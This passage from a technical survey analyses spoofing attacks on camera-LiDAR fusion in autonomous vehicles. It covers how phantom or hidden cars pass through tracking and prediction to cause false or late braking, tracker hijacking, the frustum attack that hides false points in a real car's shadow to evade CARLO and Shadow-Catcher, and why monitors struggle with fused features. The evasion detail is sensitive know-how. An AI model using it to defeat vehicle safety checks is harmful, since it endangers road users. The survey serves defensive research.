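| Scenes, target objects and false sensor data | One system may face easier attacks |
| Definition of success | Any overlap is easier to achieve than a nearly correct position |
| Attacker's knowledge and computing time | A tailored attack could make one stage look weaker |

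Researchers would need to run each scene with and without the attack. A phantom object should count only if the detector found nothing at that position in the clean run. This would avoid blaming the attack for false detections that happen anyway, which are common with detectors such as EPNet. Researchers would also need LiDAR-only and camera-only versions as controls to see whether fusion reduced the error or just carried over one sensor's weakness.

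The experiment should include attacks that add phantom objects, remove real ones and shift their apparent positions. It should falsify LiDAR, camera and radar data separately and together. It should also include several late-fusion rules, since the choice of rule can reverse the result.

Each system should face two versions of every attack. In the fixed version, all systems receive identical false data, which isolates differences in how they respond. In the adapted version, the attacker tailors the data to each system with equal effort, which tests whether an apparent advantage holds against an attacker who knows about it. Khan and colleagues report that attacks designed to exploit fusion itself have been studied relatively little, so resistance to existing attacks may overstate a system's security.

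Finally, the test needs enough scenes to detect differences between systems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 independent scenes per system. Using the same scenes for every system can reduce that number. The test also needs more than one training run per design, because two networks with the same design can learn different weights and so rely on their sensors to different degrees.

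## From a perception error to braking and steering

Most experiments described so far end at the detector's output. A phantom or missing car changes how the vehicle drives only if the error gets through tracking, prediction and planning. Some of these steps filter out errors, while others enlarge them.

### How long the vehicle can wait

To stop from speed v within distance d, a vehicle needs a constant deceleration of

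a = v² / (2d)

A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s must brake at 225/40, or 5.6 m/s², to avoid hitting a stopped car 20 m ahead. This is hard braking, but most cars can manage it on a dry road. If the tracker needs 0.3 seconds of detections before it reports the stopped car, the vehicle travels another 4.5 m and must then brake at 7.3 m/s² to stop in the remaining 15.5 m.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Deceleration needed | Result of braking at 8 m/s² |
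|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 5.6 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 0.3 s | 15.5 m | 7.3 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 9.0 m/s² | Hits the car at 5 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 5 m | 22.5 m/s² | Hits the car at 12 m/s |

If the brakes and tyres can deliver at most 8 m/s², the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision by braking alone after a delay of more than 0.4 seconds. A removal attack therefore needs to hide the car for only part of the 1.3-second approach. Once it has delayed braking by half a second, the vehicle can avoid a collision only by steering.

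### Starting a track

Trackers usually wait for repeated detections before they create a track, because detectors sometimes report objects that aren't there. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design for camera tracking, in which the tracker creates a track after H consecutive frames with a detection and deletes it after R frames without one. The paper cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

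Confirmation filters out brief phantoms, but it also applies to real cars. An attacker can therefore hide a car that has no track yet without blocking every detection, as long as the tracker never receives H detections in a row.

The next table compares a tracker that accepts the first detection with one that requires three in a row, which takes 0.3 seconds at ten object lists a second. The comparison assumes that the attack's outcomes are independent between frames and that the detector makes no other errors. The phantom gains a track if the tracker confirms it at any time during the 13 lists of the approach, but the vehicle can stop for the real car only if the tracker confirms the car within the first four.

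| Attack success per frame | Rule | Phantom gains a track | Real car gains no track in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | First detection | Over 99.9% | 6% |
| 50% | Three in a row | 62% | 81% |
| 80% | First detection | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 80% | Three in a row | 99% | 99% |

Requiring three detections blocks many phantoms if the attack works only half the time, but almost none against the stronger attack. In both cases it makes hiding a real car much easier, so engineers who tune the rule to prevent unnecessary braking may increase the risk from removal attacks.

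### Keeping a track

A car that already has a track is harder to remove. With the settings above, an attacker has to fool the camera detector in 60 consecutive frames. Even if the attack succeeds in 98% of frames, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only 30%.

During the gap in detections, the tracker estimates the object's position from its last known velocity. For a stopped car that velocity is zero, so the estimate stays correct. If the attack begins when the vehicle is 20 m away, the tracker keeps the car's track for the rest of the approach. The attack would have to start at 50 m for the tracker to delete the track by 20 m.

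Some systems drop objects much sooner. The Autoware merging component described earlier removes an object from the published list after one missed update following a LiDAR detection.

A tracker that keeps objects for a long time after they stop being detected also keeps phantoms for longer. Suppose false points make a car appear 20 m ahead for 0.3 seconds, just long enough for the tracker to confirm it. If the tracker then keeps the car for 2 seconds and the planner brakes at 7.3 m/s² throughout, the vehicle slows from 15 m/s to about 0.4 m/s. If the tracker keeps it for half a second, the vehicle slows to 11.4 m/s.

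| | Phantom car | Removed car |
|---|---|---|
| Before a track exists | Attacker must produce enough detections in a row | Attacker must keep interrupting the detections |
| Once a track exists | False data can stop, and the track remains for a while | Attack must last longer than the tracker's memory |
| Effect on driving | Unnecessary braking, with a risk that a following car hits the vehicle | Late braking or none |
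| When the attack ends | Vehicle can speed up again | Car may need a new track, with less distance left |

### Moving an existing track

An attacker can also avoid both thresholds by shifting an existing track, which Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking. An adversarial patch makes the camera detector stop reporting the target's real box and report a similar box slightly to one side. The false box overlaps the expected position, so the tracker assigns it to the target's track and calculates a sideways velocity from the shift.

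By the time the patch stops working, the track may have moved too far to match the real car. The tracker can then keep the false track for up to 2 seconds, and it takes 0.2 seconds to start a new track for the real car. A parked car can appear to pull into the lane, or a car ahead can appear to leave it.

The researchers tested the method on 20 video clips from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. Hijacking succeeded nearly every time when they attacked three consecutive frames, while attacks that only erased the target's box succeeded in at most 25% of cases. The tracker used only camera data, so a LiDAR measurement might have corrected the position. The experiment still shows that slightly displaced detections can mislead a tracker designed to tolerate missing ones.

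The Kalman filter that Apollo and many other systems use for tracking combines each new measurement with a prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K sets the weight given to each measurement. In a simplified example that ignores velocity, if K is 0.3 and one detection of a stationary car is wrong by 2 m, the position estimate moves by 0.6 m. If the same error lasts for five frames, the estimate moves by about 1.7 m. Smoothing therefore reduces a brief error more than a persistent one.

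A tracker can also reject measurements that are too far from the prediction. The usual test squares the Mahalanobis distance described earlier:

g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

where r is the difference between measurement and prediction and S describes how large that difference normally is. Along a single axis, if the typical difference is 0.5 m, a test set to accept 99% of genuine measurements rejects anything more than 1.3 m from the prediction. A sudden 10 m displacement fails. A displacement of 1 m passes, and the filter then adjusts its velocity estimate, which moves the next prediction in the direction the attacker wants.

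Hallyburton and colleagues applied the frustum attack to a tracker that uses this kind of test. Frustum PointNet detected cars five times a second, and a Kalman filter estimated their position, velocity and acceleration. The attack used 65 false points per frame, below the 200 allowed elsewhere in the study.

In the first sequence, the target was a car 35 m away at an intersection. The researchers placed ten successive clusters of false points behind it, spaced so that the detected car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false detections. After 2 seconds, the predicted collision was just over a second away.

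The second sequence simulated highway traffic at 25 m/s. The victim was already accurately tracking a car ahead that was travelling at the same speed. Over five frames, or 1 second, the researchers gradually moved the false points farther away. The track then showed the lead car accelerating away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up although the real gap had not changed.

These two cases show that a gradual attack can pass the tracker's test, but they don't measure how often it would. The researchers chose the scenes and used their own tracker rather than one from a complete driving system.

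### How prediction enlarges an error

Prediction extends a track into the future, so a false velocity matters more the farther ahead the software looks. If an object continues at constant velocity, the predicted position is wrong by

e(T) = e_x + e_v · T

after T seconds, where e_x is the current position error and e_v the velocity error.

Suppose a car is driving in the lane next to an autonomous vehicle, 3.5 m to the side. Three position reports, 0.1 seconds apart, place the car 0, 0.25 and 0.5 m closer to the vehicle's lane than it really is. Without smoothing, these reports give a sideways speed of 2.5 m/s, and a 2-second forecast puts the car 5.5 m from its true path, beyond the centre of the vehicle's lane. If smoothing reduces the estimated speed to a quarter of that, the forecast is still off by 1.75 m, which puts the centre of the car on the lane boundary.

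Zhang, Zhang and Mao measured this growth using the false feature maps described in the previous section. They limited the shift to 0.5 m in each of three frames and passed the detections to a tracker and a neural predictor. The tracking error reached about 1.4 m, which led to an average error of roughly 3 to 5 m along the predicted path.

A prediction counted as dangerous if it brought the target within 3 m of the victim. On the simulated dataset, this happened in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the fusion network and on how much the attacker knew about the predictor. On real driving data, it happened in 7% to 11%. The study used only scenes in which the two vehicles started within 10 m of each other, so these rates do not apply to traffic in general.

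An attacker who spoofs a sensor would find it harder to shift a detection so precisely in every frame than one who transmits false features. But an onboard tracker would process the shifted detections the same way in both cases.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated two other ways a modest error can spread. Both demonstrations used recorded nuScenes data, with BEVFusion for detection, AB3DMOT for tracking and Trajectron++ for prediction.

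**Label flipping.** The researchers changed a nearby object's label from car to motorcycle. The tracker, AB3DMOT, treats the two classes separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle. After the wrong label had lasted 0.5 seconds, the tracker discarded the car's track and its motion history. The new track was too short for Trajectron++ to use, so the system made no prediction for the object, even though its box was still in the right place.

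Losing the predicted path of a stopped car might matter little, because the planner can still stop for an object without one. The loss is more dangerous when the car is crossing the road or changing lanes. Apollo and Autoware both consider object type when tracking, but their responses to a changed label depend on their specific rules.

**Pose error.** In the other demonstration, the researchers added errors of less than 1 m to the vehicle's estimate of its own position before detection and tracking. The software uses that estimate to place surrounding objects on a common map, so stationary objects appear to move if the error changes from frame to frame. If the error grows by 10 cm per frame at ten frames a second, they appear to move at 1 m/s. In the published example, the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the one with the position error.

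That case shows that correct LiDAR and camera detections can still lead to a false prediction. That case and the same researchers' LiDAR-delay test each cover a single scene, so neither gives a failure rate.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

Zhang, Luo and colleagues created the System Error Propagation Graph to compare such chains of errors. Its nodes represent physical attacks, errors in parts of the driving system, and physical consequences such as braking or a collision. The connections between nodes have conditions that an error must meet to spread. For example, a LiDAR error passes through fusion only if it dominates the fused result.

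Each node also has attributes. Three of them matter most for the cases above.

| Attribute | Meaning | How the graph uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error | Falls to medium at best if uncontrolled outdoor conditions reduce accuracy |
| Continuity | How reliably the error lasts over successive frames | Medium is enough to corrupt a track, but a false prediction requires high |
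| Distance | How close the error is to the victim vehicle | Must be close to cause braking or a collision |

The other attributes cover the size of the error, whether the victim is moving and whether the error changes over time. Some processing steps can raise an attribute's level. Tracking can increase continuity from medium to high by bridging frames where the attack fails, and prediction can turn an object at medium distance into a conflict close to the vehicle.

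In the researchers' LiDAR spoofing example, an attacker can cause unnecessary braking in two ways. In the first, false points create a phantom object directly in front of the vehicle, and the planner brakes immediately, but phantoms this close are difficult to produce. In the second, the attacker creates a moving phantom farther away. The tracker assigns it a velocity, the predictor forecasts that it will cross the vehicle's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

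A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s needs to decelerate at only 2.8 m/s² to stop before a stationary phantom 40 m ahead, and later frames have 2.7 seconds to correct the error. If the phantom seems to approach at 10 m/s, the predicted collision is 1.6 seconds away. Simulating an approach lets the attacker avoid the limits on close-range spoofing, but the attacker has to move the false points consistently over many frames.

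The graph helps find conditions that an attack study has left out, but it does not calculate the probability of a crash. Any attack that succeeds in less than 90% of frames gets medium continuity at best. In the confirmation example above, that limit applies to success rates of both 50% and 80%, yet the phantom gained a track in 62% of cases at the 50% rate and 99% at the 80% rate.

Fifteen security researchers each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six questions, at least 90% rated their graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty.

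Applying the graph to earlier research also showed that, of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. For the other 55, a successful attack on one sensor's detector does not show that the error would reach the tracker of a vehicle that uses several sensors.

### Braking in Apollo and in a reacting simulation

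Hallyburton and colleagues also ran the frustum attack on Apollo, a complete driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. A target car drove between the victim and the attacker. Partway through, false points appeared in front of the target car, and Apollo detected them as a new, nearby object. Apollo commanded emergency braking, and the victim car stopped in the lane.

The researchers had no clear way to change LiDAR data while the simulator was running, so they recorded the sensor data, added the false points afterwards and ran Apollo on the altered recording. They then replayed Apollo's control commands in the simulator. The commands matched those of the original drive until emergency braking began. After that, the recorded sensor data no longer matched the braking vehicle's position. The test therefore shows that the attack made Apollo brake, but not how Apollo would have behaved once it had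 slowed down.

They had also planned to test false points behind the target car, which had been more effective in their earlier experiments, but could not because Apollo had very little ability to take evasive action. It hardly reacted even when given correct data about a car driving straight towards it. A planner's limitations can therefore hide the effect of an attack and also make ordinary driving less safe.

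Zhang, Zhang and Mao let the vehicle respond to the false data as it drove in the CARLA simulator. The vehicle's software ran detection, tracking, prediction and adaptive cruise control in every frame. They tested shifts in both directions, again limited to 0.5 m per frame.

| Attack | Runs affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Car in the next lane shifted into the vehicle's lane | 9 of 12 | Braking on a clear road, with speed falling by 52% on average within a second |
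| Stopped car partly blocking the lane shifted out of it | 4 of 10 | Braking delayed until the time to collision fell from 2.6 s to below 1.5 s |

The second scenario resembles the case of the stopped car 20 m ahead, but the vehicles drove more slowly. A vehicle 1.5 seconds from a collision can stop with a deceleration of 2 m/s² at 22 km/h (6.1 m/s), but would need 5 m/s² at 15 m/s. A delayed decision in this test therefore did not always make a crash unavoidable. In the worst run, however, the time to collision fell to 0.1 seconds while the vehicle continued at 22 km/h.

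### Smoothing and selective prediction in real systems

Testing an attack on just a detector, a tracker and a predictor can overestimate its effect, because complete driving systems contain additional rules. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that Apollo, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting its motion and may skip prediction if the object is moving too slowly.

They contrast this with a physical experiment by Lou and colleagues, who placed objects around a parked car. The objects caused small errors in the car's detected position, which a predictor treated as movement, so the vehicle software braked to give way. Apollo would not have predicted any movement for the parked car, so the error would not have reached planning.

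Apollo also selects its prediction method according to the scene. Earlier researchers attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, the predicted path mainly follows the lane. A false sideways movement of 1 m might therefore have much less effect on a marked road than it did in the experiments with a neural predictor alone.

A false prediction is also hard to sustain. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which maintaining the error for six frames was much harder than producing it in one.

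These rules would not protect against a stationary phantom in the vehicle's lane, because the planner has to stop for it even without predicting any movement. Skipping prediction for slow objects could even help an attacker who makes a moving car appear stationary. Smoothing also delays the response to a real car that brakes suddenly, because the filter cannot at first distinguish a change of speed from a measurement error.

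### Planners without an object list

End-to-end driving systems replace some or all of these separate programs with a network trained to produce a path or control commands from sensor data. TransFuser, a research system (not the TransFusion detector discussed earlier), combines camera and LiDAR features and uses the result for planning. UniAD uses only cameras. It still tracks objects and predicts their motion, but it passes learned features between these tasks and to the planner.

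An error can affect an end-to-end planner without creating a phantom object or completely hiding a real one. A modular system keeps a stopped car on its object list as long as the car's confidence score is above a threshold. An end-to-end planner has no such threshold, so a partial change in the features can shift the planned path slightly or weaken the braking. The planner may also have no rule requiring three detections in a row. Unless the network has learned to use earlier frames, one corrupted frame can affect the next command immediately, though a correct frame can reverse the effect just as quickly.

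An attacker can also target the controls without choosing an object to hide or create. *UniAda* (2026) presents a single faint image pattern that works across many camera images and changes steering and acceleration together. On three end-to-end systems, the pattern increased steering error by 2.9° to 8.6° more than the strongest earlier method. A steering error soon produces a heading error, and a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s with a 3° heading error drifts 0.8 m sideways every second. An attacker projecting light onto a scene would probably struggle to reproduce such a faint pattern.

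*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested how camera attacks affect driving in a simulator that responds to the vehicle's actions. The tests used TransFuser and Interfuser, which both combine cameras with LiDAR, and left the LiDAR data unchanged. One attack imitated blur caused by sound, another imitated coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and a third altered the images digitally to make detectors report ghost objects.

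The driving score is

score = percentage of route completed × infraction penalty

The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives the results for blur.

| Blurred frames | TransFuser: route | Penalty | Score | Interfuser: route | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
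| None | 100% | 1.00 | 100 | 74% | 1.00 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 100% | 0.36 | 36 | 100% | 0.70 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 100% | 0.18 | 18 | 75% | 0.35 | 26 |
| Every frame | 65% | 0.002 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.16 | 1.5 |

TransFuser's penalty of 0.36 corresponds to two collisions with vehicles, even though fewer than two of the simulation's 20 frames per second were blurred. A penalty of 0.002 corresponds to about twelve such collisions. With every frame blurred, both systems also left their lane and eventually got stuck against an obstacle.

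The networks failed despite correct LiDAR data, but they may still have used it. Blur removes lane markings and traffic-light colours, which LiDAR cannot easily replace. A fairer test of the fusion would count only collisions with objects that the LiDAR measured clearly.

The results for the other attacks are erratic. TransFuser scored 100 when strong interference affected every fourth frame but 21.6 when it affected every 11th. Interfuser scored higher in several attacked runs than without an attack. The researchers used one route of 1,130 m, and most of the penalties match those for a handful of infractions in a single run. One more or one fewer collision could therefore change the ranking. The collapse under continuous blur is clear, but the smaller differences are not reliable evidence about either system.

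Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the commands. The controller's caution also made Interfuser stop unnecessarily in ordinary driving, and it ran out of time after 74% of the route. A tracker that accepts the first detection involves the same trade-off.

Without an object list, researchers cannot simply count phantom and removed objects to measure an attack, and many existing attack detectors do not apply because they need boxes or class scores. Closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors measure next, therefore matter more. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares UniAD with VAD, another camera-based planner, and finds that their results on recorded data do not consistently match their results in closed-loop driving. An attack that greatly changes a planned path on a recording might do little harm on the road,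 or the reverse.

Such tests also need a baseline for difficult traffic. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD both scored above 0.8 for driving and route completion in ordinary simulated traffic, but did much worse when other vehicles behaved aggressively, even though nobody had tampered with their sensors. If researchers test a sensor attack only in demanding scenes, they could blame it for failures that the planner would have produced anyway.

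## Why a spoofed input is harder to inspect inside learned features

A program that monitors perception for spoofing can examine the raw sensor data, the features inside the network or the detected objects, but it needs something to compare them with. The table shows what it can use at each stage when false LiDAR points create a phantom car 20 m ahead, or when an attack deletes the points of a real car stopped there.

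| Data | Possible comparison | Phantom car | Removed car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | How a solid object blocks laser pulses | Pulses may have passed through the car | Road behind the car may still be hidden |
| Separate object lists | One sensor's objects with another's | Only the LiDAR list has a car | Only the camera list has a car |
| Fused features | Values recorded in ordinary driving | Values may be unusual | Values may be unusual |
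| Fused object list | Earlier lists and the road map | Car appears suddenly | Car disappears, or was never listed |

The comparison for fused features is the weakest, because it rests on what is usual rather than on what is physically possible.

### How a solid object blocks the laser

A real car stops the pulses that hit it, so the LiDAR cannot measure the road directly behind it. The hidden area is the car's shadow. For an object lower than the LiDAR, the shadow's length on flat ground is

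L = d · h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far end of the object, h its height and H the height of the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is 2 m above the road, a stopped car 1.5 m high whose far end is 24.5 m away hides about 74 m of road.

In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) checked 607 objects in KITTI scenes by hand and found shadows behind 597 of them. The exceptions included people standing directly in front of a vehicle, whose shadows the researchers could not separate from the vehicle.

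Each false point replaces one genuine point farther along the same beam, so a phantom made of only a few false points leaves some road points visible behind it. To imitate a shadow, the attacker needs enough false points to empty the whole area behind the phantom. In the KITTI dataset, a 2 m square of road contains 859 LiDAR points on average at 5–10 m but only 196 at 15–20 m, so an attacker limited to 200 points could imitate a shadow at the longer distance. For this reason, Hau and colleagues claim their check works only up to about 10 m.

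The phantom 20 m ahead is already outside that range, and the 6,000 points that Sato and colleagues later injected might produce a convincing shadow at close range too. Hau and colleagues acknowledge that no defence would be viable if an attacker could match the LiDAR's own point density.

### CARLO and Shadow-Catcher

CARLO, the defence that looks for pulses passing through an object, begins with a simple ratio. For each detected box, it takes the points that lie in the same direction and calculates

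g = N_behind / (N_front + N_inside + N_behind)

Suppose 300 pulses travel towards a phantom on an empty road. If 60 return as false points, 40 hit the road in front of the box and 200 hit the road behind it, then g, the share of pulses that land behind the box, is 0.67. If a real car stood there and stopped 290 of the 300 pulses, g could be no higher than 0.03.

When g is inconclusive, CARLO runs a slower test. It divides the box into 25 cm cubes and calculates how many of them a pulse has crossed. A real car's box contains few crossed cubes. The slower test takes about 100 ms per car, but CARLO runs it so rarely that the average time per car is 8.5 ms.

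CARLO's designers tested it in 2020 on three LiDAR-only detectors, with phantoms 5–8 m ahead. It cut the success rate of the strongest attack from over 95% to under 9.5%. CARLO caught about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fake. The 99.5% figure depends on how many phantoms the test contains, so it isn't a false alarm rate and would be lower in ordinary traffic, where phantoms are rare.

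Shadow-Catcher, the system that Hau and colleagues built, examines the area behind the box instead:

1. It calculates the region that the detected object should hide.
2. It looks for LiDAR points up to 20 cm above the ground in that region. Points close to the object or near the centre line count most, because a real shadow should be emptiest there.
3. If the resulting score is too high, a classifier examines how the points cluster. It decides whether the object is a phantom or a real object whose shadow an attacker has filled with false points.

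The third step exists because an attacker can make the check reject real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues did this to CARLO, which has no such step. They placed random false points behind real cars, and CARLO rejected at least 40% of those 50 m away. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 points to deceive their classifier in the same way if the shadow started out empty. Known attacks could place at most 200 points at the time, but newer attacks can place more.

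In a test with 600 phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5–8 m ahead, Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of the phantoms and mistakenly flagged 6.9% of the real objects. With ten real objects in view and independent errors, about half of all frames would contain at least one false alarm. At ten frames a second, that is around five frames every second. The classifier in the third step could correct some of these false alarms.

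### Hiding a phantom in a real car's shadow

Both checks assume that nothing else blocks the pulses. In the frustum attack, false points behind a real car lie in that car's shadow, so the area behind the phantom is already empty.

In the earlier example of a car with 238 LiDAR points and 20 false points about 7 m behind it, nearly all the points in that direction are on the real car, in front of the phantom's box. Some are inside the box and almost none are behind it, so the ratio g is close to zero, as it would be for a real object.

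Hallyburton and colleagues reproduced both defences and applied them to attacks that had succeeded without a defence. The table shows the share of these attacks that still succeeded and the share of real objects that Shadow-Catcher wrongly rejected.

| Detector | Attacks that passed CARLO | Attacks that passed Shadow-Catcher | Real objects Shadow-Catcher rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
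| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

Shadow-Catcher rejected real objects more often than phantoms with every detector in the table. With Frustum PointNet, it rejected 97% of real objects but only 42% of phantoms.

Several differences between the two studies help explain this reversal. Hau and colleagues used the dataset's boxes, which are more accurate than a detector's, so they could predict each shadow more precisely. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, Hau's team also tuned the system on its test data. The frustum phantoms stood at least 5 m behind their targets, and most were probably beyond the 10 m range that Hau and colleagues claim. The false points also fell in the real car's shadow, which could make the real car look suspicious. Hallyburton and colleagues also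 had to reimplement the software because the original code was not available. The results are strong evidence that the check is fragile with a real detector, but they don't measure its performance under the conditions it was designed for.

The CARLO result covers only false points 5 to 16 m behind the real car. CARLO might well reject a phantom 20 m ahead when a real car is 30 m ahead, because the pulses that hit the real car would have to pass through the phantom's box.

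Even phantoms placed without regard to the camera evaded CARLO at 30 m, because fewer pulses travel towards a distant object, leaving less evidence that any passed through it.

### Finding a removed car by its shadow

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher start from a detected box, so neither can find a car that the detector missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) instead searches the point cloud for empty regions, or shadows, and then looks for the obstacle that caused each one. The paper reports that this method matches shadows to objects accurately and estimates the obstacle's distance precisely.

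If an attack deletes the lidar points of the stopped car 20 m ahead, the car still blocks the laser, so the stretch of road behind it should still have no points, even though there may be no car in any sensor's object list.

High-frequency removal would make it harder to detect a hidden object by its shadow, because some of the scattered points would land in the shadow. Empty regions can also occur without an attack. Some of the phantoms that Shadow-Catcher missed stood where the LiDAR had failed to measure the road, so a search for shadows could wrongly flag such a gap as a hidden object.

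### Comparing the sensors before fusion

LIFE, which stands for "LIDAR and Image data Fusion for detecting perception Errors", is a countermeasure that Liu (2021), in *Secure and reliable deep learning in signal processing*, proposes for attacks on either sensor. It works outside the detector. As Hallyburton and colleagues describe it, LIFE makes three comparisons:

- It matches objects detected by the camera with objects detected by the LiDAR, as seen from the front.
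- It uses a pair of cameras to locate selected image features in 3D and looks for a LiDAR point at each location.
- It predicts what each sensor should record and compares the prediction with the new data.

These comparisons suit phantoms that ignore the camera, which have no matching object in the image.

Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE against the frustum attack, but they argue that LIFE would fail to detect it. The first and third comparisons take place in the image, where the phantom lies inside the real car's outline. The second could in principle expose a false distance, since two cameras can measure depth, but it starts from the image features and looks for matching LiDAR points. If the real car's LiDAR points are still there, each feature on the car finds its match, and the software never checks what the extra points correspond to. LIFE's designers acknowledge that it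 cannot detect false points that are mostly behind or very near real objects.

A check that started from the LiDAR points might do better. It would test whether the cameras also measure a surface at each point's distance. For the phantom 27 m ahead, the cameras would measure a surface at 20 m instead. The check would need stereo depth accurate enough to separate the two distances, which is harder at longer range.

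*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) also compares the sensors before merging their results. It adds a monitor that estimates the probability of a mismatch between the sensors' data, and it keeps LiDAR and single-camera tracks separate until a later step combines them. The study reports a large reduction in attack success. It also finds that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the fusion systems it examined relied heavily on LiDAR for 3D data. In feature-level networks, by contrast, unaltered LiDAR data gave little protection against camera patches.

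All of these comparisons need sensor data that have not been merged. After intermediate fusion, a program that receives only the merged map cannot make them directly.

### A single fused cell

A simplified cell with one camera feature c and one LiDAR feature l shows what fusion removes. Suppose the network computes

fused value = max(0, 0.5c + l − 1)

and higher values mean stronger evidence of a car.

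| Scene | c | l | Fused value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, clear to both sensors | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| LiDAR phantom on an empty road | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Real car in darkness | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real car deleted from the LiDAR data | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two scenes produce the same fused value, although the sensors contradict each other in only one of them. Every pair for which 0.5c + l = 2 gives a fused value of 1. Later layers that receive only this value cannot respond differently to the phantom and the real car.

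The last two scenes also match. The camera feature for the hidden car is as strong as it would be without an attack, but it isn't enough on its own to bring the sum above zero, and the rectifier outputs zero for both −0.5 and −1.

Keeping c and l separate would let the software distinguish the clearly visible car from the phantom, and the removed car from the empty road, but not the phantom from the real car in darkness, because those two have identical features even before fusion. The software could tell them apart only if it also had information that the image was dark.

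### Counting channels

A real cell has many channels, and the same loss can occur among them. In the earlier example, a BEVFusion-type network joined 80 camera channels and 256 LiDAR channels into 336. Suppose the next layer produces 256 channels. Before the nonlinear function, it computes

z = Wx + b

where x contains the 336 joined features and W is a table of weights with 256 rows and 336 columns. A system of 256 equations cannot determine 336 unknowns. There are at least 336 − 256 = 80 independent directions n for which Wn = 0, so

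W(x + n) + b = Wx + b

Moving the joined features in any of these directions leaves the fused features exactly as they were.

Looking at neighbouring cells does not, in general, restore the missing information. A 3×3 convolution mixes neighbouring cells, but if the output map has as many cells as the input map, the layer still produces fewer numbers than it receives. For a map of 10,000 cells, it turns 3.36 million numbers into 2.56 million, which leaves at least 800,000 directions in the input undetermined. The rectifier can discard more information.

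### Why detection is still possible

Because of the channel count, no method can always recover the original inputs from the fused map, but detecting an attack may still be possible for two reasons.

An attacker can't freely choose the 336 feature values, because they come from camera and LiDAR networks whose input images and point clouds the attacker controls only partly. These values follow patterns and occupy a small part of the possible range. Even if two inputs could in theory share a fused value, there may be no spoofing attack that can produce the second one.

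The network computes its detections from the fused feature map, so the false points must change that map to make the network report a car on an empty road. The attack stays hidden only if the changed map also resembles one produced by unspoofed data from a scene with a real car.

A phantom that resembles a real car in one fused channel can still differ from it in another. Suppose the cell above has a second fused channel, max(0, c). Its value is 1 for the clearly visible car and 0 for the phantom, so the disagreement between the sensors leaves a trace. Neighbouring cells may contain more traces. For example, the LiDAR features behind a sparse phantom could still show road where a real car would have left a gap.

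Khan and Hasan argue that in a coordinated attack on early fusion, once the software has attached false camera data to matching false points, the combination is "mathematically indistinguishable from a real object". This could be true of the values attached to each point if the attacker matched both sensors perfectly. It does not follow for the whole scene, because the phantom would also need a plausible shadow and consistent motion.

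### No units, no correct value and no origin

Even when inspectors find a trace in the fused features, they may struggle to recognise it as evidence of spoofing, because feature values have no fixed meaning. A LiDAR point 20 m away means the same thing in every vehicle, but a fused feature of 3 can mean different things even in one network. If engineers multiplied a channel by 10 and divided the weights applied to it by 10, the value would become 30 and the detections would stay the same. This holds even with a rectifier in between, since max(0, 10z) = 10 · max(0, z). A rule such as "values above 20 are impossible" would therefore depend on the network's particular weights rather than on the properties of cars or roads.

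Fused features also have no known correct values to check them against. Driving datasets record where the real objects were, so researchers can score predicted bounding boxes, but the datasets don't include the correct value of each feature channel. If engineers retrain the network, a channel may respond to something else entirely, and a monitor built for the old network would need retraining too.

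The merged map also does not record which sensor contributed what, as separate object lists do. An unusual value may come from false LiDAR points, a dirty camera lens or a rare but real object.

A monitor can instead learn what features look like in ordinary driving and flag large departures. Liu proposes a detector of this general type, FOOD, which uses a network's features to recognise data unlike its training data. Liu developed it for classifying wireless signals, so it shows that features can help detect unusual data, but not how well this works on a fused driving map.

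If night scenes were rare in its training data, such a monitor might flag a real car in darkness because the sensors disagree. If they were common, it would learn to accept that disagreement, which a phantom can also produce. It would also have difficulty with the frustum attack, because the camera features come from a real car.

Earlier frames could provide the missing reference. A monitor could compare the current map with one that a network predicts from those frames, as in Zhuo and colleagues' tests, and treat a large difference in the cells 20 m ahead as a warning. The monitor would still need a way to tell a phantom from a car that had just pulled into the lane.

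### What heatmaps leave out

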